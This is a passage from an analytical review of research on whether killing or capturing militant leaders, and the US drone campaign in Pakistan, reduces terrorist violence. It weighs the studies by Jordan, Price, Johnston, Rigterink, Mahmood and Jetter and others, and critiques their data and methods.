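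Craig Whiteside describes a case that fits this account. In June 2006 a US air strike killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the Jordanian founder of al-Qaeda in Iraq. The group replaced Zarqawi, a controversial foreigner, with a little-known Iraqi bureaucrat. It also standardized how it chose leaders and attached authority to the office rather than the person holding it. Whiteside considers these reforms crucial to the group's survival as the Islamic State of Iraq, the forerunner of ISIS.

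Stewart also argues that size, bureaucracy and social services are typical of insurgencies that control territory. Jordan may therefore have shown mainly that insurgencies survive decapitation better than small terrorist cells do.

Price and Jordan seem to disagree most sharply over religious groups, which Price considers easier to destroy than nationalist ones after decapitation. His raw counts suggest that both are partly right.

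| Type of group | Ended after losing a leader | Ended without losing a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 17 of 36 (47%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Nationalist | 23 of 36 (64%) | 23 of 38 (61%) |

Losing a leader was associated with a much larger increase in collapse among religious groups, but religious groups that lost a leader still collapsed less often than nationalist groups that did. Jordan's claim that religious groups are resilient is about how many survive, while Price's is about how much difference the loss makes. The counts do not adjust for age, and younger groups have had less time to collapse.

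### Removals and failed attempts

Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) found that decapitation is effective in guerrilla wars, contrary to what Stewart's suspicion about insurgencies implies. Johnston collected 118 attempts to kill or capture top insurgent leaders in 90 campaigns and compared the 46 that removed the leader with those that failed. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken had already used this method to study assassination attempts on national leaders. The comparison is a natural experiment to the extent that luck decides which attempts succeed. In 1916, for example, agents working for the US general John Pershing poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who reportedly drank at least half of it and became only slightly ill.

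In years when an attempt succeeded, the war was 27 percentage points more likely to end, and the government was 32 points more likely to win, than in years when attempts only failed. Johnston's subgroup coefficients imply that governments won in 15 of the 44 campaign-years with a successful removal and in 1 of the 58 with only failed attempts. Governments won in about 5% of all campaign-years.

Such a gap could also arise if failed attempts made matters worse, for instance by killing bystanders. Johnston checked this by comparing years with successful attempts and years with failed ones to similar campaign-years that had no attempt. Successful removals raised the chance of victory by about 29 percentage points, while failures lowered it by about 2, a change indistinguishable from zero. This largely answers Jordan's complaint that he needed a comparison with groups that had kept their leaders,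 though he could match campaigns only on observable traits. Her other point about failures still stands, since anger over dead civilians may have effects he did not measure.

It is harder to establish whether luck separated the successful attempts from the failed ones. Johnston compared the two sets of cases on type of government, income per person, population, military personnel, terrain and distance from the capital. Only population differed noticeably. None of these factors measures who was winning at the time.

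Johnston's list of 46 removals includes Velupillai Prabhakaran, leader of the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. The army killed him in May 2009 as it overran the last strip of land his fighters held, so it is at least as likely that the victory led to his death as the reverse. Johnston recorded whether a victory came in the same calendar year as an attempt, so his data cannot show which came first.

A few such cases would not overturn the result. If 5 of the 15 victories were like Sri Lanka's and were excluded, governments would still have won in 10 of 39 years with a removal, or 26%, compared with 2% after failed attempts. The difference would disappear only if most of the victories were of this kind. However, the cases are not fully independent. Seven of the 46 removals were of Sikh separatist leaders in Punjab, where the whole insurgency collapsed in the mid-1990s.

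The evidence on violence is weaker. Johnston's simplest model shows attacks about 24% higher after a successful removal than after a failed attempt, though the difference could be due to chance. Attacks are about 52% lower when he adjusts for region and type of attempt, and 81% lower when he also adjusts for the previous year's attacks. If luck alone had decided which attempts succeeded, the successes and failures should have been similar, and adjusting for their differences should not have changed the estimate so much. His estimates for victory stay between 31 and 34 percentage points whatever he adjusts for.

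Johnston also found that killing leaders raised the chance of victory by 37 percentage points and capturing them by 7, though the effect of capture was not distinguishable from zero. Price found no reliable difference between killing and capturing leaders. Two of Johnston's own examples of effective decapitation were the captures of Guzmán in 1992 and of Abdullah Öcalan, the Kurdish leader whom Turkey seized in 1999. Counting only victories in the same year may make killing look more effective, because armies often kill leaders in final battles, while using a captured leader's information to destroy his group may take longer.

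### Leaders, time and group death

Price and Johnston restrict their data to each group's top leader or leaders, while Jordan includes other senior figures. In her review, she argues that this restriction may bias the results toward success and hide earlier losses among deputies. The restriction also fits poorly with US policy, which targets many mid-level leaders. This is a good reason not to apply their findings to a campaign that mostly kills deputies and foot soldiers, but it does not undermine what they found about top leaders. If deputies are easier to replace, including them would lower the average effect, which may partly explain Jordan's more pessimistic result.

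Price thinks a two-year deadline for collapse is too strict and compares it to judging chemotherapy by its short-term side effects. Jordan replies that if a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else may have ended it.

Price and Jordan's data differ less than their dispute suggests on how often groups collapse soon after losing a leader. Price reports that 40 groups ended within two years of such a loss. Set against his 204 removals, that is about 20%, not far from Jordan's 17%. Their disagreement is about how often groups would have collapsed anyway. Price estimates that groups last about 16 years on average, which implies that very roughly 12% would end in any two-year period. By this crude comparison, 20% is an increase, but a much smaller one than his hazard ratios suggest. The comparison probably understates the effect, because the average lifespan already includes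 groups that lost leaders.

A more basic question is whether group death is the right measure. Price prefers it because records of attacks are poor. In the Global Terrorism Database, a widely used catalog of incidents, 36% of attacks have no known perpetrator. But Price treats a group as dead when two years pass without a recorded attack, so his measure also depends on those records. Groups can also change their names, split or merge. Price had to decide how to treat merged groups, and he counted them as alive as long as the umbrella organization survived.

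Al-Qaeda in Iraq shows how badly attack counts can mislead. Jordan's book, drawing on the same database, attributes 68 attacks to the group in 2005, 5 in 2006 and 41 in 2007. Al-Zarqawi died in June 2006, and by this count attacks fell by 93% that year. But in Tankel and colleagues' roundtable, Whiteside reports that he collected 1,104 statements from the group and its successor in 2006 alone, over 90% of which claimed one or more specific attacks. Late that year, the US military was close to giving up Anbar province to the group.

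The error hides evidence that would have supported Jordan's thesis, since the group remained very active after losing its founder. It also bears on Johnston's estimates of violence, which use the same database. Such gaps distort results most when they change around the time of a removal, which may happen when a war becomes too intense for reporters to record each attack.

### Closer to the political aim

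Victory is the outcome in these studies that comes closest to a political aim, but Johnston measured it in a single year. Three of his cases count equally as successful removals, though their later histories differed. Indonesia captured Xanana Gusmão, the leader of the resistance in East Timor, in 1992, and ten years later he became the first president of an independent East Timor. Russia killed the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev in April 1996. The war ended that August on terms that left the separatists in control, and fighting resumed in 1999. In Angola, the army killed the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi in February 2002. His movement signed a ceasefire within six weeks, and the civil war did not resume.

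Jordan and Johnston also disagree about when decapitation worked against the Shining Path. Johnston says Guzmán's capture in 1992 crippled the group's bid for power, while Jordan dates the significant decline in its activity to the arrest of a later leader in 1999. Both can be right, because a group may lose any chance of taking over the state and still carry out attacks for years.

The end of a group does not always mean that its opponent has won. Price treats the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front, a guerrilla coalition in El Salvador, as ending in 1991 with a peace agreement, but it became a political party and won the presidency in 2009. Such a negotiated end may serve a government's aims well or badly, but it counts the same as a police victory in a survival model.

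Removing a leader can also affect people outside his group. In the same roundtable, Colin Clarke cites research on Mexican drug cartels in which the loss of leaders created openings for competitors, some more violent than the original target. Removing a leader may instead frighten other groups and deter them. Tominaga examines such spillovers in *Killing Two Birds with One Stone?*, and Jordan summarizes his results as uncertain but consistent with deterrence in certain cases.

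| Study | Outcome measured | Step in the chain | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan (2009) | Two years of inactivity after a removal; eventual collapse | The group's own attacks | 17% of removals succeeded; 53% of decapitated groups collapsed, against 70% of others |
| Price (2012) | Time until the group stops attacking | The group's own attacks | Yearly risk of ending 3.6 to 6.7 times as high |
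| Johnston (2012) | Number of insurgent attacks | The group's own attacks | From a slight, uncertain rise to a fall of 81%, depending on adjustments |
| Johnston (2012) | End of the war in the same year | Total violence, within one campaign | 27 points more likely than after a failed attempt |
| Johnston (2012) | Government victory in the same year | Political aim, in part | 32 points more likely than after a failed attempt |
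| Jordan (2019) | Group survival and activity | The group's own attacks | No significant effect on survival; the most active groups became more active |
| Tominaga | Effects on other groups | Total violence | Uncertain; deterrence in certain cases |

The choice of outcome explains only part of the disagreement. Jordan and Price both studied whether groups end and still reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they compared decapitated groups with different sets of other groups. Johnston, whose result was more favorable, measured a different outcome, but he also used a different comparison and focused on top leaders in guerrilla wars. His results for victory are the strongest evidence here that removing a top leader can help a government win, provided that the successes were not mostly cases in which the government was already about to win.

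## Strikes that hit and strikes that missed

Johnston compared, year by year, insurgent leaders whom governments killed or captured with leaders who got away. The US drone campaign in Pakistan allows a similar comparison month by month. The CIA fired repeatedly at the leaders of several militant groups and killed only some of them. Journalists recorded the dates, so researchers can follow each group after a hit and after a miss.

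As in Jones and Olken's original study of assassination attempts, the misses indicate what would have happened if the target had lived. Rising violence may prompt a strike, but it does not cause the chance events that make one miss, such as the target leaving the house ten minutes early. The comparison is unreliable if whatever helps a strike hit the leader also changes later violence. An informer might, for example, give away both the leader and the group's bomb makers.

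### Fifteen hits and thirty misses

*The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020) is the most detailed study of this kind. Rigterink coded 443 accounts of drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015, compiled by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a nonprofit British newsroom. The data cover 13 militant groups. In 137 strikes, the target was a named person whom the Bureau's reports called a leader. Stanford's Mapping Militants Project, which profiles groups and their leaders independently of strike reports, recognized the target as a leader in only 45 of these cases. Rigterink's main analysis uses those 45 strikes, of which 15 killed the leader and 30 missed him.

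She took monthly counts of each group's attacks from the Global Terrorism Database. In simplified form, her model is

ln(attacks + 1) = group's usual level + month's general level + effect of being targeted + extra effect of a hit

with separate effects for each of the six months before and after a strike. The group's usual level accounts for lasting differences between large and small groups, and the month's general level for surges that all of them shared. The extra effect of a hit is the quantity of interest, since it compares the change after a leader's death with the change after his escape.

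Groups carried out 47.7% more attacks in the second month after a hit than after a miss, 70.3% more in the third and 52.5% more in the sixth. They averaged seven attacks a month after a miss, so these increases amount to roughly three to five more attacks in each of those months. The increases in the other three months were smaller and could be due to chance, but the six together were statistically significant (p = 0.02). Misses had no detectable effect. Over 15 months, Rigterink found an average increase of 17% and no significant later drop of the kind that would occur if groups had merely brought planned attacks forward.

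In most of the misses, the leader had left or not yet arrived, survived with wounds, or turned up alive after credible reports of his death. To test whether luck separated hits from misses, Rigterink compared them on more than 40 characteristics, including earlier strikes, location and the leader's importance, and only the year differed clearly. With only 45 strikes, however, a sizable difference can go undetected. Nine of the 30 misses, but only two of the 15 hits, involved a man who at some point headed his group. Within six months, Pakistani military operations against the group followed 37% of misses and 13% of hits. Those operations could have suppressed attacks after misses and so made hits look worse. When Rigterink controlled for them, using data that ended in March 2013, her estimates rose instead of falling.

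The difference in year is harder to dismiss, because hits came about two years later than misses on average. This is partly built into the data, since the strike that kills a leader always comes after any that missed him. Ten of the 15 leaders who died had survived at least one earlier strike, and the data include six strikes on Qari Hussain of the Tehrik-i-Taliban Pakistan (TTP), the main alliance of Pakistani Taliban. Meanwhile, the 13 groups' attacks rose more than eightfold between 2004 and 2015. Comparing hits with misses without accounting for the year would therefore wrongly attribute some of that growth to the hits.

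Rigterink's model removes growth that all the groups shared, but not growth specific to one of them. Her alternative model replaces the monthly levels with a separate steady trend for each group. She describes the results as very similar, but the estimates fell by about half, to at most 34%, and were no longer jointly significant (p = 0.18).

Newspapers might also pay more attention to a group after its leader dies. To test whether this alone could produce significant results, Rigterink simulated data in which strikes had no effect but newspapers reported every attack after a hit and only some after a miss. When newspapers overlooked 5% of the attacks that followed a miss, nearly half of the simulations had at least one significant month. Newspapers had to overlook about 35% of those attacks before 95% of the simulations did. One significant month would therefore be weak evidence, so Rigterink's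 case depends on having found three.

### Al-Qaeda's branches

The result depends most on which attacks are counted as al-Qaeda's. Six of the 15 hits killed al-Qaeda leaders in Pakistan, and Rigterink counted attacks by all of the group's branches, including those in Iraq, Yemen and North Africa. Al-Qaeda's core organization and its South Asian branch carried out only 44 of these 1,849 attacks. When Rigterink counted only those 44, the effect of a hit was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.72). She acknowledges that readers who reject her broader definition may have to conclude that killing a leader does not change how often his group attacks.

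Rigterink includes al-Qaeda's branches because some of their leaders spent time in Pakistan's tribal areas, al-Qaeda's leadership in Pakistan at least tried to control the branches, and the United States struck that leadership partly to weaken them. These are good reasons to look for an effect in Yemen, but attacks there could have risen for local reasons. In 2011, for instance, al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch seized towns during an uprising against the country's president. That August, a drone killed Atiyah Abd al-Rahman, a senior al-Qaeda leader, in Pakistan. Rigterink's main model cannot separate the effects of his death from those of the upheaval in Yemen.

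She also ran a version that split attacks by world region and allowed each region its own level of violence in each month. The estimates stayed positive but were small and jointly insignificant (p = 0.46). In her main data, the increase came from attacks outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. Rigterink suggests that a new leader finds it hardest to control distant operatives. The same pattern would appear if distant wars had intensified for reasons unrelated to the strikes.

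Her data are therefore strong evidence that killing leaders in Pakistan did little to reduce their groups' attacks in the short term, and weaker evidence that it increased them.

### The rank of the dead

The drop from 137 leaders to 45 matters beyond this study because governments and journalists often report the number of leaders killed as a result in itself. Rigterink argues that US counterterrorism agencies have an incentive to inflate a man's importance once a drone has killed him, and strike databases rely on reports that reflect the agencies' claims. She found that the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank whose data earlier studies used, described the dead as leaders even more readily than the Bureau did. The Bureau recorded the deaths of all but one of the leaders the foundation listed as killed, but did not always describe them as leaders.

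Some of the other 92 strikes may also have targeted important people. The Stanford project names leaders who are visible in open sources, and a real mid-level commander might not be. But even if half of the 92 targets were leaders, a third of the original labels would be wrong. Militant groups commonly confirm a recognized leader's death with a eulogy or funeral photographs, whereas some of the disputed "leaders" appear in reports only under a common nickname.

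The number of leaders killed is therefore a corrupted proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial failure can occur on the attacker's own side, even when nobody lies. An official who has a body and an ambiguous nickname can sincerely prefer the interpretation that makes the strike worthwhile. If officials do this regularly, the count of dead leaders will rise with the number of strikes even if the force gets no better at finding leaders. Of the 443 strikes that Rigterink coded, 15, or about one in 30, killed a leader whom the Stanford project recognized.

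Inflated labels also distort studies that compare hits with misses, because a target's reported rank can depend on whether he died. Suppose a force targets 20 real leaders and 40 foot soldiers and kills half of each. Reports list the 20 dead foot soldiers as commanders and omit the 20 who escaped. A researcher using these reports will count 30 hits and 10 misses, a success rate of 75% instead of 50%. If killing a real leader raises attacks by 60% and killing a foot soldier has no effect, the researcher will estimate an increase of only 20%.

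Rigterink's results changed in roughly this way when she used the Bureau's 137 leaders. The estimated increase fell from 70% to 23% in the third month and from 52% to 11% in the sixth, though it rose slightly, to 54%, in the second. Inflated labels could explain most of this weakening, but so could a smaller effect from killing genuine mid-level commanders.

Her remedy was to use a source that did not depend on strike reports, much as Stumborg and colleagues recommend. Another remedy is to record the disagreement. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs (2012), an Israeli research institute, lists Israel's targeted killings from 2000 to 2008 with the army's description of each target in one column and the Palestinian response in another. The army described the first man on the list, Hussein Abayat, as a militia leader whom it suspected of masterminding many shootings.

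### Why violence might rise

Rigterink tested four explanations for the increase in attacks and favors a principal-agent problem like the one Blanken and Lepore describe in armies, with a militant leader as the principal and his fighters as the agents. A leader controls his fighters by giving orders and punishing those who disobey, both of which can expose him to surveillance. In Pakistan, leaders afraid of drones stopped using phones, gave up meetings and lost touch with their fighters for months. A successor usually has less authority and may be more reluctant to communicate, since surveillance has not yet detected him.

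Less control over fighters leads to more violence only if they want more of it than their leaders do. In *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015), the political scientist Max Abrahms asks why groups attack civilians when doing so tends to harden governments against their demands. *Explaining Terrorism*, by Abrahms and Potter, argues that groups with weak leadership do so because low-level members have stronger incentives to harm civilians. Those members may want loot or promotion, while experienced leaders have learned that such attacks reduce public support for the group. The paper finds that groups in the Middle East and North Africa without centralized leadership were more likely to attack civilians. It also traces how the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group, turned to terrorism after pressure on its leaders gave its junior members more freedom.

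Some direct evidence supports this difference between leaders and followers. Rigterink cites Jasko and LaFree's study of more than 1,300 members of radical groups in the United States, in which leaders were less prone to violence than followers. She also cites intercepted letters in which al-Qaeda's leaders repeatedly told its branches to commit less violence against Muslim civilians.

Rigterink's other three explanations are capacity, signaling and backlash. If a group loses capacity, it may replace a few ambitious attacks with many simple ones. It may also attack more often to signal that it can still fight or to take revenge, and these two motives would look much the same in the data. She uses "backlash" narrowly, to mean a reaction to civilian deaths. The explanations differ on which attacks should increase.

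| Explanation | Prediction | What Rigterink found |
|---|---|---|
| Control | More attacks on civilian and private targets | Yes |
| Control | More attacks that the group does not claim | Yes |
| Control | More splintering and infighting | Yes |
| Control | A larger effect in centralized groups | Yes |
| Control | A larger effect for the first leader killed | Weak support |
| Capacity | More failed attacks, fewer victims per attack, softer targets, attacks closer to home | No |
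| Signaling | Attacks soon after the strike, or on US targets | No |
| Signaling | More attacks on military targets, and more claimed attacks | Yes |
| Signaling | A larger effect for prominent leaders | Weak support |
| Backlash | More attacks after strikes that killed civilians | No |

The control explanation appears much better supported than its rivals, but several of the results behind it are fragile. Almost every attack in the data counts as an attack on a civilian target (an average of 5.06 per group per month, out of 5.07), so the test on civilian targets largely repeats the main result. The evidence on attacks against private targets is more independent, though weaker (p = 0.08). Infighting was rare, with 40 recorded instances, and its level in the months before a hit already differed from its level in the months before a miss. The finding about centralized groups rests on al-Qaeda,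 whose branches are disputed, and on the Taliban, which lost one leader in the data.

Attacks also rose in most categories, including attacks on private and military targets and both claimed and unclaimed attacks. This general rise does little to distinguish loss of control from signaling. The unclaimed attacks and the splintering support loss of control, because a group that wants to display its strength has reason to take credit and stay united. Attacks did not rise significantly until the second month, which also fits poorly with signaling.

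Attacks tended to fall after strikes that killed many civilians, which seems to count against backlash. But attacks were already following a different trend before those strikes, so Rigterink warns against concluding that civilian deaths reduce terrorism. Even so, backlash is unlikely to explain her main result. By the lowest estimates, misses killed an average of 4.6 civilians and hits killed 0.9, so any backlash should have been stronger after misses.

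### Which targets, and which leaders

A group can become more dangerous to civilians without attacking more often. In *Leadership Matters* (2017), Abrahms and Mierau compared successful and failed strikes in the Afghanistan-Pakistan region and in Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. After successful strikes, groups in both regions shifted their violence from military to civilian targets. They consider the best-supported explanation to be that the strikes empowered lower-level members.

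Rigterink credits them with pioneering this approach in Pakistan but points out that their data forced them to combine all the groups in the region into one series ending in 2011. Since hits became more common over time, any gradual shift toward civilian targets could look like an effect of the hits. Her own data let her account for such trends, and she found that attacks on military targets rose after a hit, so the fighters became more violent without turning away from soldiers.

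Abrahms does not think the theory applies to every group. In Northeastern University's *Why drone strikes on leaders are a good tactic for fighting ISIS* (2022), he argues that governments should first find out whether a leader restrains his followers. He considers ISIS unusual because it is "maximally extreme", which would leave its leaders little violence to prevent. This qualification is sensible but makes the theory harder to refute, since anyone can say after a strike that the leader did or did not restrain his followers. A fair test would require researchers to classify leaders before the strikes.

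*The Leader of ISIS is Dead, but Are Targeted Killings Effective?* (Klein, 2022) provides a rough check by comparing ISIS attacks in Iraq and Syria under Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, who died during a US raid in October 2019, with 62 attacks in the first two months under his successor. The choice of targets did not change significantly, as Abrahms would expect. Suicide attacks fell from 10% of attacks to 1.6%, and average casualties per attack fell from 11.2 to 4.1, which suggests that ISIS had lost some of its skill. But al-Baghdadi's years included the period when ISIS ruled large cities. When Klein looked only at 2018 and 2019, the average was 4.1 casualties before his death and 5.8 after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

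Rank may matter as much as ideology. Mines, Milton and Jadoon (2022) argue in *Targeting Quality or Quantity?* that top leaders delegate operations for security, so lower-ranking leaders actually control the foot soldiers. Killing lower-ranking leaders should therefore be more likely to lead to indiscriminate violence than killing top leaders. They examined Islamic State Khorasan, the ISIS branch in Afghanistan, using weekly data on attacks and leadership losses in 72 districts from 2015 to 2019.

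According to Klein's review of the research, the quality of attacks falls most noticeably after mid-level leaders die. A group that loses the man who both plans its bombings and disciplines its gunmen may carry out fewer sophisticated attacks but more shootings of villagers. Whether a force should count his death as progress depends on which kind of violence it most wants to prevent.

### The Israeli campaign

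Researchers also disagree about the effects of Israel's killings of Palestinian militants during the second intifada, the uprising that began in 2000. David Jaeger and Daniele Paserman (2009) also compared successful and failed attempts. Rigterink places their work among the studies that found targeted killing effective at reducing the number or intensity of attacks. She places Hafez and Hatfield (2006) and Kaplan, Mintz and Mishal (2006) among those that found no effect or a harmful one. Researchers who find harm emphasize revenge, martyrdom and recruitment.

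Part of the disagreement may come from differences among the strikes. Klein reports that suicide bombings increased after Israeli killings that caused unintended deaths, compared with those in which only the intended target died. An average over both kinds could show a benefit, a harm or no effect, depending on the mix in the period studied. This evidence also limits how far Rigterink's finding on backlash can be generalized, which concerns a different population and method of killing.

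Whether a strike appears to have worked also depends on which outcome is measured. Suppose a group carries out 20 attacks a month, 12 on soldiers and 8 on civilians. After its leader's death it carries out 15, 5 on soldiers and 10 on civilians. Total attacks have fallen by a quarter, as one would expect from Jaeger and Paserman's result, and a staff that tracked only the total would report success. But attacks on civilians have risen by a quarter, consistent with Abrahms and Mierau's result.

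Other evidence for targeted killing concerns its effects inside the group. Klein notes that groups that rely on suicide attacks tend to use them less after targeted killings, and that fear of informers can turn a group against itself. After US drone strikes killed several senior ISIS members in spring 2016, the group executed at least 43 alleged spies between April and June. A study that compares hits with misses may not detect such effects if a near miss causes as much suspicion as a death.

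### Groups that live under drones

In all of these comparisons, the groups whose leaders survived faced the same campaign as those whose leaders died, so the comparisons cannot show the effect of the campaign itself. Suppose that a group would carry out 20 attacks a month if nobody hunted its leaders, and that fear of drones cuts the number to 10. A hit then raises it to 15 for six months. Comparing hits with misses would correctly show that killing the leader increased attacks by 50%, even though the campaign kept them below 20 throughout. The threat of strikes could instead increase attacks, if leaders who go into hiding lose control of their fighters. Rigterink states that her results cannot settle this, and Abrahms and Mierau's comparison has the same limit.

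Rigterink's time horizon is also short, at 15 months or less. The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin has suggested that a surge in attacks may be part of a group's disintegration. If so, the first year after a leader's death would give a misleading picture. Rigterink replies that the groups she studied showed no sign of decline by the end of her data. This is reasonable for the period up to 2015, but she is comparing the groups with their own past rather than with what they would have done without the strikes.

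Attack counts also don't measure how a leader's death affects the chances of a settlement. Pakistan's government often made deals with militant groups, and Rigterink cites research that documents 24. In 2013, a drone killed the TTP's leader, Hakimullah Mehsud, when he was reportedly ready to join peace talks. The group then split over whether to negotiate, and its attacks rose sharply. Mehsud might never have signed an agreement, or might have broken it, but a government that wants an agreement needs someone on the other side who can make his fighters keep it.

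## The drone campaign in Pakistan and why its studies disagree

Researchers have compared weeks, districts and weather conditions to find out whether the drone campaign as a whole made Pakistan safer, and they have reached opposite conclusions.

The CIA carried out its first known drone strike in Pakistan in June 2004. Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, count 420 strikes from 2006 to 2016. All but two hit the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, a region of about three million people on the Afghan border, and 93% hit two of its seven districts, North and South Waziristan. The number of strikes rose from a few a year to 122 in 2010, then fell to 10 in 2015. The main targets were al-Qaeda, the TTP and the Haqqani network, an insurgent group that fought in Afghanistan from bases in North Waziristan. Saeed and Spagat, in *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide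 Bombings in Pakistan*, use the New America Foundation's data up to 2018 to put the death toll at 2,366 to 3,702, including 245 to 303 civilians.

Pakistan's government publicly condemned the strikes but privately helped with them. Saeed and Spagat cite a leaked US cable from August 2008 in which the prime minister, Yousuf Raza Gilani, told the American ambassador, "We'll protest in the National Assembly and then ignore it." Pakistani intelligence also pointed the CIA toward militants who had carried out attacks inside Pakistan, so militant attacks could lead to drone strikes as well as result from them.

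### Fewer attacks near the strikes

Patrick Johnston followed his study of insurgent leaders with one of the drone campaign. Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, counted militant attacks on civilians and drone strikes in each of the seven tribal districts for every week from January 2007 to September 2011. They tested whether a district had fewer attacks than expected in weeks when drones struck it, after adjusting for districts and weeks much as Rigterink adjusted for groups and months.

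They argue that the result is causal because small accidents determine the week in which a strike happens. Clouds may hide the target, or the drone that finds him may be unarmed and have to wait for an armed aircraft. An official who must approve the strike may be away. If such accidents move a strike from one week to the next, weeks with and without strikes should otherwise be alike.

The districts averaged 0.88 attacks a week, and Johnston and Sarbahi's model implies that one strike lowered this by 23%, to 0.68. They call the drop about five percentage points, but the coefficient behind that figure, 0.049, appears to be a number of attacks per 100,000 residents, which comes to 0.2 attacks in a district of average size. The number of people killed or wounded fell from 2.77 to 1.73 a week, though they warn that this probably overstates what drones could achieve. Attacks fell further in weeks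 when a strike killed a senior militant. Rigterink found more attacks after leaders' deaths, but the increases began in the second month, so a group might be briefly paralyzed and then become harder to control.

Johnston and Sarbahi found no reliable effect after the week of the strike. Even within that week, their data do not separate attacks before the strike from those after it. Chance variation in the timing of strikes also cannot rule out every other explanation. Mahmood and Jetter point out that militants travel and hold meetings when they reorganize, which makes them easier to find, and that they probably carry out fewer attacks during that time. Strikes would then coincide with quiet weeks without causing them.

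Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, estimated the effect of the whole program instead of single strikes. In the year before it began, the area it later covered had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. They found that the program reduced these monthly totals by 9 to 13 attacks and 51 to 86 casualties. The strikes' damage could not account for such a large drop, so Mir and Moore attribute much of it to anticipation. Militants who expected a strike at any time traveled less, communicated less and had less trust in each other. According to Saeed and Spagat, Mir and Moore assign three-quarters of the reduction to anticipation.

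A week-by-week comparison would largely miss the effect of anticipation, as would a comparison of hits with misses. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. At the 2010 peak of about ten strikes a month, Johnston and Sarbahi's estimate of 0.2 fewer attacks per strike implies about two fewer attacks a month. That is about a fifth of the total reduction that Mir and Moore found, so anticipation would account for most of the reduction.

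In *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, Mir describes how this fear affected the groups. After the United States expanded its surveillance in 2008, al-Qaeda and the TTP lost bases, suffered desertions and split politically, and these effects seem to have lasted until 2014. Leaders and fighters suspected each other of spying for the drones. Surviving mid-level members interviewed by Mir described manpower shortages, not a stream of angry recruits. The groups hesitated to accept those who did come forward because any of them might be an informer.

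These interviews give some evidence for anticipation, which would otherwise be only a label for effects the strikes themselves cannot explain. But men who stayed in a group and survived may know little about people elsewhere who took up arms on their own. Pakistan's army also put pressure on militants, with four major offensives in 2008 and 2009. Such events are more likely to bias an estimate of the whole program's effect than one that compares neighboring weeks. If militants responded by leaving Waziristan, attacks there would also fall, even if the militants kept fighting elsewhere.

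Mir does not expect the same results everywhere. In Pakistan the United States knew a great deal about the local population and could act on leads quickly, with help from Pakistani intelligence and drones at nearby bases. In Yemen, at least until 2013, it had neither advantage.

### Wind as an instrument

Economists often deal with confounding by looking for an instrument, something that changes how much of a treatment people receive but has no other connection to the outcome. Mahmood and Jetter use wind. Drones are light and fly badly in strong gusts, and a US military guide sets the limit for a typical drone at a crosswind of about 28 kilometers an hour. If wind prevents strikes but does not affect militants, then the difference in violence after windy and calm days must come from the strikes:

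effect of one strike = difference in later attacks ÷ difference in strikes

Suppose that 100 windy days have 2 fewer strikes than 100 calm days and are followed by 8 fewer attacks. Each strike would then have caused 4 attacks on average. The calculation doesn't use the CIA's reasons for striking, so those reasons cannot bias it.

An instrument has to meet two conditions. First, it must have a clear effect on the treatment, which researchers usually check with an F-statistic that should be above about 10. If the effect is weak, the estimate involves dividing by a number close to zero, so small chance variations in the data can produce very large estimates of either sign. Second, the instrument must affect the outcome only through the treatment. Data can cast doubt on this condition but cannot prove it. Mahmood and Jetter checked that wind did not predict militant attacks or Pakistani military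 operations on the same day.

Even a good instrument measures only the effect of the treatment it changes. The CIA might delay a strike on a famous leader until the wind drops, so the estimate mostly reflects strikes that the agency was willing to abandon.

An ordinary regression on Mahmood and Jetter's data shows no relation between strikes and attacks over the following week. Using wind as the instrument, they estimate that each strike adds about 4.4 attacks a day for a week. From this they calculated that strikes caused 16% of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan from 2006 to 2016, and 2,964 deaths. The published version, *Gone with the wind* (2023), raises these figures to as much as 19% and more than 3,000 deaths. It also finds that strikes led to more anti-American protests and more online searches for radical Islamist terms. Newspaper articles about drones became angrier but also expressed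 more positive emotions.

In *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023) obtained the data and reproduced every result. The main finding held when they dropped all the control variables, switched to different software and let an algorithm choose the controls, but not when they added year fixed effects, which restrict the comparison to windy and calm days within the same year.

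| | Original model | With year fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the link between wind and strikes (F-statistic) | 19.4 | 1.06 |
| Extra attacks a day after one strike | 2.9 | −3.7 |
| p-value | 0.004 | 0.46 |

The wind had seemed to prevent strikes mainly because the calmer years were also the years with more strikes. Within individual years the link was inconsistent, and in 2013 and 2014 there were more strikes on windier days. Wind cannot explain the rise from five strikes in 2007 to 122 in 2010. American policy changed over those years, as did many other things that affect terrorism. The estimate of −3.7 is not evidence that strikes reduced attacks, because the instrument is so weak that the estimate is almost entirely noise.

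The size of the original estimate also suggests that it does not describe a reaction to individual strikes. If each of the 420 strikes had caused 4.4 extra attacks a day for seven days, together they would have caused about 12,900 attacks, more than the 11,461 Pakistan had in the whole period. The figure of 16% assumes 4.4 attacks per strike in total, which would be right if the model were comparing long periods with more strikes and more attacks to long periods with fewer of both. Haddad and colleagues found that this comparison produced the result, and it brings back the confounding that the instrument was meant to remove.

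### Suicide bombings and attacks in cities

Saeed and Spagat used a similar method but counted only suicide bombings, from July 2008 to 2016. Their first instrument combines cloud and rain, which make it harder for a drone's operators to see a target and guide a missile to it. Their second is the closure of Shamsi, an air base in southwestern Pakistan from which the CIA flew drones. Pakistan closed it in late 2011 after NATO forces accidentally killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at a border post.

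They estimate that each strike in North Waziristan caused about 0.4 suicide bombings within a week and at least one within a month. They attribute 27% to 33% of Pakistan's suicide bombings to strikes. Most of the increase in the first week occurred 100 to 300 kilometers from North Waziristan, and little occurred beyond 400 kilometers. A study limited to the tribal areas would miss much of such a reaction.

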